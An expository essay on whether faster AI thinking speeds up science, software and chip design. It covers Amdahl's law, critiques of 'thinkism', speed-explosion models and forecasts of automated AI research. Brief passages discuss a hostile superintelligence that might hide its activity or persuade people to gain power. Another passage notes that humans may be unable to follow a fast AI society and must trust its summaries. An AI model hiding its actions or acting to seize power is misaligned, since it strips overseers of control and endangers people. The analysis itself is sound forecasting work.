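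Human groups run into the same difficulty, and also waste effort on communication. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and a team that anyone on the internet could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky concedes that the example is much weaker because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game. Copies of one AI would also cooperate more easily than strangers, since a skill that one copy learned could be given to all of them.

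A faster machine gains what Yudkowsky calls "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. A conversation with one statement every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 statements. A processor from 2013 could perform about 100 times as many steps in a day. Computers had this depth for years without producing anything like human reasoning, which is strong evidence that the number of steps matters less than what each one does.

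For this reason, Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a main cause of rapid gains in machine intelligence. He expects more from better algorithms, which can reduce the number of steps a thought needs. He also warns against running an AI slowly on a huge amount of hardware to gain more time to react. If its slowness came from poor algorithms, improving them could make it much faster without new chips.

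Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million shows how large such an improvement can be. A program that adds them one at a time needs about a million steps, while one that uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs three. The first program would have to run more than 300,000 times faster than the second to finish in the same time.

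## Where a fast thinker has to wait

Most jobs include some time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. A programmer waits while tests run, and a biologist waits while cells grow. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole task when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so the speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). The table applies the law to projects that spend different shares of their time on thinking:

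| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | Speedup if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |

A project that is half waiting gains almost as much from thinking ten times faster as from thinking 10,000 times faster.

### Whole tasks in Sol's fast mode

Cerebras timed whole tasks on the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol and on the Ultrafast version, which writes tokens up to 14 times faster. On work of matched quality, the fast one finished a sample of legal, financial, engineering and similar office tasks 5.6 times sooner. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, it finished 6.9 times sooner. Rearranging Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time that went on writing tokens:

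p = (1 − 1/speedup) / (1 − 1/s)

If tokens came 14 times faster throughout, the results are:

| Task | Measured speedup | *p* | Limit with infinitely fast tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 5.6 | 0.88 | 8.7 |
| Exam questions | 6.9 | 0.92 | 12.6 |

In an office task that takes the standard version an hour, the model would spend about 53 minutes writing tokens and the other 7 on things like running a program or waiting for a web page. The fast version cuts the 53 minutes to less than 4 but leaves the 7 unchanged, so the task takes just under 11 minutes, and almost two-thirds of that is waiting.

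Cerebras sells the hardware, and it warns that speedups vary with the workload. The figure of 14 is also a maximum. If tokens came only ten times faster on these tasks, the limits would rise to about 11.5 and 20. Speeding up the other programs the model uses would raise them further.

A fast machine also has to wait for people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI's research teams might normally start experiments overnight and read the results the next morning. OpenAI says the fast mode could let them complete several rounds in a working day. The company also uses the mode to investigate faults in its own services, but engineers still decide which repairs to deploy. As the model takes less time, their decisions take up a larger share of each round.

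### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that waiting would prevent fast machines from transforming the world suddenly. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly says the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it well enough.

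His main example is ageing. The existing scientific literature doesn't contain enough information to explain how cells age, so even a superhuman reader would need data from new experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would also learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

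Kelly therefore expects "not much" to happen on the day after a superhuman AI appears, and tells his readers to relax. But he also expects AI to speed up science, perhaps by a lot. He argues convincingly that AI won't produce instant results in any field that needs new data. His argument doesn't establish how long the results would take, and even a cure for ageing that took five years would be an enormous change.

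James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence* (2018), uses a similar argument against Bostrom's idea that a takeoff might last only days or hours. Fodor says that AI research will depend on human-level thinking until machines surpass people, and that no scientific project has ever made so large an advance in days. He allows that a sped-up brain emulation might change this, but notes that Bostrom expects AI to arrive before emulations.

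In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor argues that a machine that surpassed people would still need new technologies to overpower them. Somebody would have to build and test prototypes, and he thinks most simulations that could replace those tests are too demanding for any computer in the foreseeable future. Manufacturing would add delay, because a new kind of factory needs parts from machine tools that other factories have to make first. The project would also need permits, contracts and trained staff. Fodor expects all this to take many years, or even decades.

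A commenter on Fodor's post replies that self-copying machines could start from one small sample and double in number every 100 seconds. In two hours they would double 72 times:

2^72 ≈ 5 × 10^21 machines

This assumes that they never run short of materials or energy. Nobody has built such a machine, and another commenter doubts that it would survive among the microbes that already compete for everything edible. The reply does show that Fodor's estimate of years depends on the machine using ordinary factories.

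### Faster and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct response to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a capable AI could run them faster, make them smaller, do many at once and choose better ones.

Laboratories already do many at once. The essay describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Suppose a researcher is looking for one useful compound among a million, and cells take three days to react to a compound:

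| Method | Longest time needed |
|---|---|
| One compound at a time | 8,200 years |
| 1,536 at a time | 5.4 years |
| 1,536 at a time, after ruling out 99% of the compounds | 3 weeks |
| All million at once | 3 days |

Fast thinking would help most with the third method, which requires a good theory of which compounds to ignore. All of the methods take at least three days to produce a result.

Making an experiment smaller can shorten the wait. *Think Twice* suggests that an experimenter could drop a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, so roughly 240 small trials take as long as one large one. Biology benefits less, because cells don't grow any faster in a smaller dish.

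The essay also predicts that simulation will replace many experiments. Once researchers have tested part of a model against reality, they can run that part at computer speed, much as engineers design bridges by calculating from known laws. A reader of Kelly's essay similarly argues that for scientists who work with digital models, experimenting is a kind of thinking. Kelly's objection still applies to the first test of each model, but researchers need to do that test only once and can then use the model thousands of times.

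Another reply is that a better mind learns more from each result. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits of information, but they already knew what he looked like. Twenty Questions also works only because the players already know the things they are choosing from. Scientists who study ageing, by contrast, may not have thought of the right explanation yet.

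History gives the reply better support. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Someone only had to think of it and try, without waiting for an experiment. Examples like this are easier to find in hindsight, though, and they don't show how many other such ideas remain to be found.

*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. It guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. The figure is rough because engineers had begun work on several of these inventions earlier. Experiments had the same physical limits in wartime as in peacetime, so much of the usual delay must have come from shortages of money, people and urgency.

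### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, estimates how much AI could speed up biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can direct experiments by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. He expects them to achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup.

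He expects as much as a tenfold speedup because a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. He estimates that the field gets about one major new tool or technique each year, and that these account for more than half of its advances. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

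These are reasonable signs that more thinking would help, although each has another possible explanation. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money. Scientists spent some of the 25 years on experiments to find out how CRISPR cuts DNA, and thinking alone could not have replaced those experiments. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses, and his company would benefit if people believed them.

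He does not expect a hundredfold speedup, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same ratio as 100 in one, the shorter period leaves less room for delays of fixed length. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of animal experiments that last six months each. It will take at least two years, but laboratories could develop a thousand other treatments in that time. Amdahl's law limits the speedup of one such project, but a science made up of many independent projects can speed up by more than that once the first results arrive.

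Amodei blames some of the slowness of clinical trials on bureaucracy, but much of it on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a large study to tell the benefit from chance. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks approval arguably should have taken only about two. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year, which would allow several attempts within a decade.

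He largely agrees with Kelly about physics. Today's particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Code that waits for people

Fast machines can face delays even in software, which requires no cells or colliders. Two large studies found that AI tools greatly increased the amount of code people wrote, but reviewing and releasing it did not keep up.

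*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging adds the changes to the product. The average number of pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company reached its target. Other things at the company also changed, so the researchers' cautious estimate of the effect of AI alone is lower, at 1.46 times.

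The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It responded mainly by automating the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The company therefore avoided much of the delay by giving each change less human attention. The researchers found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. This is some evidence that the code did not suddenly get worse, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

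Code for AI research shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed code changes, in public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among the contributors with the heaviest automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is so low.

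The second study looks at what happens further along. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. For people who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
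| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Some of the drop may come from AI writing longer code for the same job. Demirer and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the human work that each stage still needs. They estimate how easily AI output can replace that work, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution, and get 0.25, which means that it replaces very little. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, where *w* is the weight of the part that AI speeds up:

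output = (w × s^(−3) + (1 − w))^(−1/3)

Amdahl's law has the same form, with −1 in place of both exponents. If *w* is one half and *s* is infinite, output doubles under Amdahl's law but rises by only 26% under this formula. One possible reason is that, under Amdahl's law, a worker who finishes the fast part early can move straight on to the slow part. In a real team, the person who saves time writing code may not be able to approve a release.

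Customers may add another delay. Since mid-2025, developers have released many more apps on three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the study doesn't show which. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may spread faster.

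### Delays set by nature and delays set by custom

Some of these delays come from physical processes, and others from rules and habits that people could change. The distinction matters because a delay set by custom can disappear quickly, as it did for many code reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied. Many delays are a mixture:

| Delay | Set by | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
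| Waiting to see whether a drug slows ageing | Biology | An early sign in the body that reliably predicts the result |
| Measuring a small benefit in patients | Biology and statistics | A drug with a larger effect |
| Building a particle collider | Construction and funding | More money, better building methods |
| Approving a drug after its trial | Rules | Quicker procedures |
| Reviewing code | Company policy | Automated review, or less review |

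The first row shows that people can sometimes avoid a physical delay without speeding up the process that causes it. Amodei expects AI to find more of these shortcuts over time, such as experimenting on cells in a dish instead of on live animals. Physical laws set a final limit, but few projects are close to it. Chip factories are another mixed case, where both building the factory and making the chips take time.

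Changing customs can be slow as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, which may take decades. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines. The research that He and colleagues review suggests that office computers likewise raised productivity between the 1970s and the 1990s only where firms also reorganised work and trained their staff.

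The software company is partly a counterexample. AI wrote almost none of its pull requests at the start of the study, but about 90% by April 2026. However, the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, its managers pushed hard for change, and adding AI to a programmer's computer is much easier than rebuilding a factory. Its developers who adopted AI submitted about 44% more pull requests to projects begun since 2022, but only about 12% more to older ones, an increase too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Hospitals, power companies and governments have even more old systems to work around.

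Some customary delays, such as drug trials and safety inspections, also protect people. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect them and admits that a badly behaved one might not. Fodor replies that even a hostile superintelligence could not ignore laws until it had enough military power to defy governments, and that gaining this power would take considerable time. His reply is weaker if the machine can hide what it is doing or persuade people to give it what it needs.

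## Faster machines designing faster machines

Waiting limits how much any one project can speed up, but a project to design faster computers is unusual because its result can speed up the next one. If AI systems design chips and then run on them, each generation of designers thinks faster than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this loop a speed explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that processor speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI takes over the design work, so that each faster processor lets the AI design the next one sooner.

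### Two years, one year, six months

Suppose the designers need two years of work to double the speed of a chip. Once they run on the new chips, they can do the next two years of work in one year, and the two years after that in six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. After ten doublings the designers think 1,024 times faster than at the start, and only about a day and a half of the four years remains. All later doublings would have to fit into that time, and speed would become infinite at the end of it.

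Yudkowsky set out this series in a 1996 essay, *Staring at the Singularity*, and predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers quotes the series but notes that Yudkowsky has since called the essay obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

A speed explosion differs from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine than people could. His argument depends on the quality of the design and would work even if every generation thought at the same speed. Good expected computers to have perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, according to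 the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to do very many things at once.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they work well together. In his example, each generation takes two years of the designers' own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If intelligence can be measured on such a scale, ten generations multiply it by about 2.6. They would take 20 years at constant speed, but less than four if speed doubles each generation.

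### Solomonoff's growing community

Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. But the loop in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, depends on machines becoming cheaper and more numerous, and none of them has to think faster than a person. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, is *c*, which starts at 1. *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, this spending adds researchers to the community. In the second, a larger community makes computing power cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years.

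For any positive rate of spending, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. If *R* is 1, the project spends enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, and *c* becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the process less than five times as long.

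Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down before that point. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the result to a single year that brought relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) argues that the speed explosion has not begun, even though chip engineers already use computers. Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers could not copy the designs. He guessed that they would finish the next generation of chips in perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because their own thinking was the main constraint. A commenter objected that engineers need powerful computers to simulate new chips.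 Yudkowsky doubted that this would matter much, but allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

The result changes if the engineers are themselves software. Give them chips that are six doublings ahead, and they do everything 2^6 = 64 times faster, including designing the next chips. If *y* is the time the engineers have experienced and *t* is calendar time, then in suitable units:

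dy/dt = e^y

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *C*. This is the same result as the series, but with speed rising continuously instead of in steps.

Once the engineers were fast, even a long delay in their research would be short for people. If they were already working 64 times faster than people and needed ten years of their own time to overcome some obstacle, people would see a pause of only 57 days. This assumes that the engineers' sensors and robotic tools speed up along with their thinking. Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic and uses it only to show how strong such a loop could be. The economist Robin Hanson commented that the model leaves out things that even the simplest growth models include.

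The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, although chips may become harder to improve. If each doubling takes *g* times as much work as the last, the total is:

2 + 2(g/2) + 2(g/2)² + … = 4 / (2 − g) years

This is finite only if *g* is less than 2. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the designers' extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, and each doubling takes two years.

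Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report that each doubling of effort on hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. That would make *g* about 1.15 and the total 4.7 years. They expect the return to be lower when only the thinking increases, and lower still near physical limits, but probably high enough for progress to accelerate. This is reasonable evidence about the cost of computation, but weaker evidence about the speed of a single train of thought, which has not improved at the same rate.

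### Three months in the factory

A chip design has to go through a factory before anyone can run on it. Suppose fabrication takes three months per generation, however fast the designers think. In months, the time needed for *n* generations is then:

48(1 − 1/2^n) + 3n

The design times still add up to less than 48 months, but the fabrication times keep adding up without limit. Each new generation eventually takes hardly more than the three months in the factory. The table also shows the effect of a 12-month delay:

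| Speed compared with the start | No fabrication time | 3 months per generation | 12 months per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2.3 years | 3 years |
| 16 times | 3.8 years | 4.8 years | 7.8 years |
| About 1,000 times | 4 years | 6.5 years | 14 years |
| About 1 million times | 4 years | 9 years | 24 years |

With a three-month delay, speed never becomes infinite, but it eventually rises 16-fold every year. That would still be extraordinarily fast.

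Whether three months is realistic depends on how many chips the designers need. Davidson and colleagues say that a factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, although it then has to finish and test the chips. They estimate that making enough new chips to match the existing stock of AI chips takes about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year. A small group of AI designers could start running on the first batch, so three months may be roughly right for them. If the whole stock has to change, 12 months is a better figure. A design that needs a new factory would take years.

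These delays could also shrink as AI improves manufacturing. If fabrication time halved with each generation, the total time would be finite again. Any fixed minimum fabrication time would prevent this, but a minimum of one week would still allow speed to double nearly every week, which people would find hard to distinguish from an explosion.

The calculation allows only one doubling per trip through the factory. At 1,000 times human speed, designers would experience 250 years while they waited three months for a chip. They might plan many generations ahead in that time and build only the last one, which would make growth much faster than the table shows. But hardware researchers have to experiment in the physical world, as Davidson and colleagues point out. If the designers need measurements from one generation of chips before they can design the next, the extra time would help them much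 less.

### Inside and outside a simulated society

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter explores who would notice a speed explosion by imagining a society of minds in a simulated world. If the computers running it become ten times faster, the inhabitants think ten times faster, but their clocks, conversations and surroundings speed up equally. They notice no difference unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. If their speed became infinite after four years, they would experience an endless future while the outside world appeared to halt.

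People outside could record the society and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind. At a constant 1,000 times human speed, the society would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year, and someone watching the replay at a normal pace would see only one of them. Hutter expects that recording equipment would eventually be too slow to keep up. People could then measure only rough statistical properties, such as the heat the computers give off. The inhabitants could send summaries at a rate people can absorb, but people would have to trust the summaries.

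Hutter adds that the society's data might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. He thinks it unlikely that intelligence has an upper limit that people have nearly reached. If it does, people could understand the slowed recordings, because the inhabitants would be quicker but not much more intelligent.

If every part of a society sped up equally, it might become vastly faster without its members noticing or outsiders understanding what was happening. But the factories that make its computers are in the physical world and cannot speed up with the rest, so its designers would notice chips taking longer and longer to arrive. Outsiders could still see new factories and deliveries at ordinary speed, even if they could not follow the reasoning behind them.

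What the society did with its extra computing power would also affect outsiders. Hutter distinguishes a society that makes better use of a fixed amount of matter from one that keeps turning more matter into computers. The expanding society would compete with people for resources and could threaten them even if its members didn't think especially fast.

### Hanson's emulated minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a different future, in which minds run at many speeds and their owners pay for each increase. The first truly capable machines are emulations of human brains, which he calls ems. Companies scan a person's brain, run it as software, train it for a job and make as many copies as they need. Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond small adjustments, so ems can become faster or more numerous, but not much more intelligent.

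The hardware cost of an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. A "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed, costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed, so an hour of thinking, as the em experiences it, costs about the same at either speed. Today's fast AI services, by contrast, charge more per token than standard ones.

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving the speed of an em (a computer emulation of a human brain) halves the computing power it needs, but its memories still take up the same amount of storage. Once storage is the main cost, slowing the em further saves little money.

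Hanson expects most ems to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed and the world economy to double every few weeks. He supports the growth rate partly with history. According to Hutter, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The two changes shortened the doubling time by factors of about 280 and 60. Another change of similar size would bring it to between about three weeks and three months, though two past changes are weak evidence that a third will happen.

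Growth this fast need not put one project in charge. A company that wants its researchers to think 1,000 times faster has to buy 1,000 times as much hardware for each of them, and its competitors can buy the same hardware. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that AI progress would depend on the whole world economy, with no single agent contributing more than a tiny part, though Hanson has not confirmed that he holds it. This view is persuasive while everyone can buy similar chips, but less so if a company designs much faster chips and keeps them for itself.

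The delays in making chips are also a problem for the growth rate Hanson forecasts. An economy that runs mainly on computers cannot double every few weeks if its factories need 12 months to double the stock of chips. His forecast therefore requires much faster manufacturing as well as faster thinking.

### Heat, distance and clock rates

Hutter and Chalmers both accept that the laws of physics would probably prevent infinite speed. More immediate limits have already slowed the doubling that the argument starts from. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay points out, Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. Clock rates rose quickly until the mid-2000s but have risen much more slowly since, mainly because of heat.

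The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to V² × f, where *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock rate. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, doubling the clock rate multiplies the power by:

2² × 2 = 8

If the work can be divided, two chips at the original rate can do as much as one chip at double the rate, using only twice the power of one chip at the original rate. Manufacturers have therefore mostly used their extra transistors to do more things at once.

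Distance sets another limit. If a step of thought takes a brain 5 milliseconds, a mind running a million times faster has 5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 1.5 metres. Any parts that have to exchange signals at every step must be closer together than that. If matching one brain takes one H100 chip, the faster mind would also use about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, and all the heat would come from a space the size of a wardrobe. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. If all of that improvement went into saving energy, the mind would need only 700 watts, but the distance limit would remain.

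Fast minds would also find it slow to talk to one another. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world. A kilo-em would experience this as just over a minute, and a mind a thousand times faster still would wait more than 18 hours. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities of ems grow and signals take longer to cross them.

Yudkowsky supposes that his engineers' minds do not yet make full use of parallel hardware, so they could keep getting faster for a while despite the stall in clock rates. Once their minds made full use of it, extra chips could only run more minds, and growth would depend on how much additional researchers can achieve, as in Solomonoff's equations.

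## Automated AI researchers that think faster than people

However fast chip designers think, they have to wait for a factory to make their chips, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips almost as soon as somebody writes it. Several recent forecasts of a fast takeoff therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. These forecasts assume that the systems doing this research will outnumber human researchers and work much faster than they do.

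### Thirty copies, thirty times as fast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts its scenario when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. The company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour as before.

These figures are a definition, not a forecast. Full automation could mean replacing each person with one slightly better system or with a million much better ones, and Forethought considers it most important to choose one meaning and keep to it. The choice still affects the results. In Forethought's simplest model, labour and computing power contribute equally to progress in software, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Extra copies get a further exponent of 0.6, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of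 each other's work:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8

30 times the speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Both together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Speed contributes about twice as much as numbers. Without it, the automated researchers would make software progress less than three times as fast.

Forethought also surveyed five AI researchers about the same 30-by-30 scenario. Their direct guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the present pace, which Forethought converts to about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined figure for software was 28 times. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

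After the initial jump, progress depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. At Forethought's median of 1.2, each doubling would at first take only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the early gain therefore comes from the initial jump, which depends on the assumed number and speed of the researchers.

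AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, uses the same two figures of 30, but with a different meaning. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that, with 5% of its computing budget, a company could run as 30 agents for each of its human research engineers. Each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They specify that this speedup refers to the time a task takes, and that the agents need not think or write 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, extend the definition to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can also decide what to study.

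The two meanings can differ greatly. If a person spends 2% of a task waiting for something AI cannot speed up, an agent has to think about 74 times as fast as the person to finish 30 times sooner. If waiting takes up 4%, the agent cannot finish 30 times sooner however fast it thinks. But an agent that needs fewer steps, or divides the task among copies of itself, could finish 30 times sooner while thinking less than 30 times as fast.

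AI 2027's definition includes the 30-fold figure, so its forecasters had to estimate when AI would reach it. Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that matches the best engineers at human cost and speed. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance typically fell 50-fold in a year. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction takes about ten and a half months. After considering other trends, Lifland's median estimate for reaching the figure from that starting point was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 13.5.

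But a lower price does not necessarily mean a higher speed. In one comparison that Lifland used, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed. In December 2025 he acknowledged that he should have estimated speed and copies instead of speed and cost. He treated a gain in speed as worth its square in copies:

30 copies × 30² = 27,000 times as much parallel labour

The corrected method gave 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on which trend he extended, so the evidence about when AI researchers might become 30 times faster is quite weak.

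AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the forecasts in AI 2027, and it predicts smaller gains before AI can do all the coding. The definition of the project's newer milestone, the Automated Coder, doesn't mention speed. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep if it had to choose between using the AI and its human software engineers for coding.

### The trade between copies and speed

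*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many automated AI researchers a company's chips could run, and how fast. Its example is a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, each able to read 720 terabytes per second from memory. The company can run many slow copies of the model or a few fast ones.

To get many copies, it puts the whole model on every chip and has each chip serve 440 copies at once. For each token, the chip reads the weights and the stored context of all 440 copies, about 16 terabytes in total:

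720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second, for 440,000 copies

To get fast copies, it spreads each model over ten chips and serves only ten copies with it. There is less context to read, so each token requires 5.3 terabytes:

10 × 720 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 1,350 tokens per second, for 1,000 copies

Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. Dean expects a company to choose a speed and number of copies somewhere in between. His detailed table lists 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 running at 430 by the end of the year.

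Dean's summary instead gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, which he equates with 500 words per second. That implies that a person thinks at ten words per second, or 600 words per minute, well above Steinhardt's 380. At three words for every four tokens, the table's 430 tokens per second come to about 320 words per second, or 32 times the human rate that Dean's figures imply.

GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest service already exceeds the speeds in Dean's table. The larger uncertainty is when a model will be able to do a researcher's whole job, and how large that model will have to be.

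### The slow corporation

Nobody has observed a company whose researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other side by asking how much an AI company would lose if its staff had much less time to think. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
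|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All as good as the best |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

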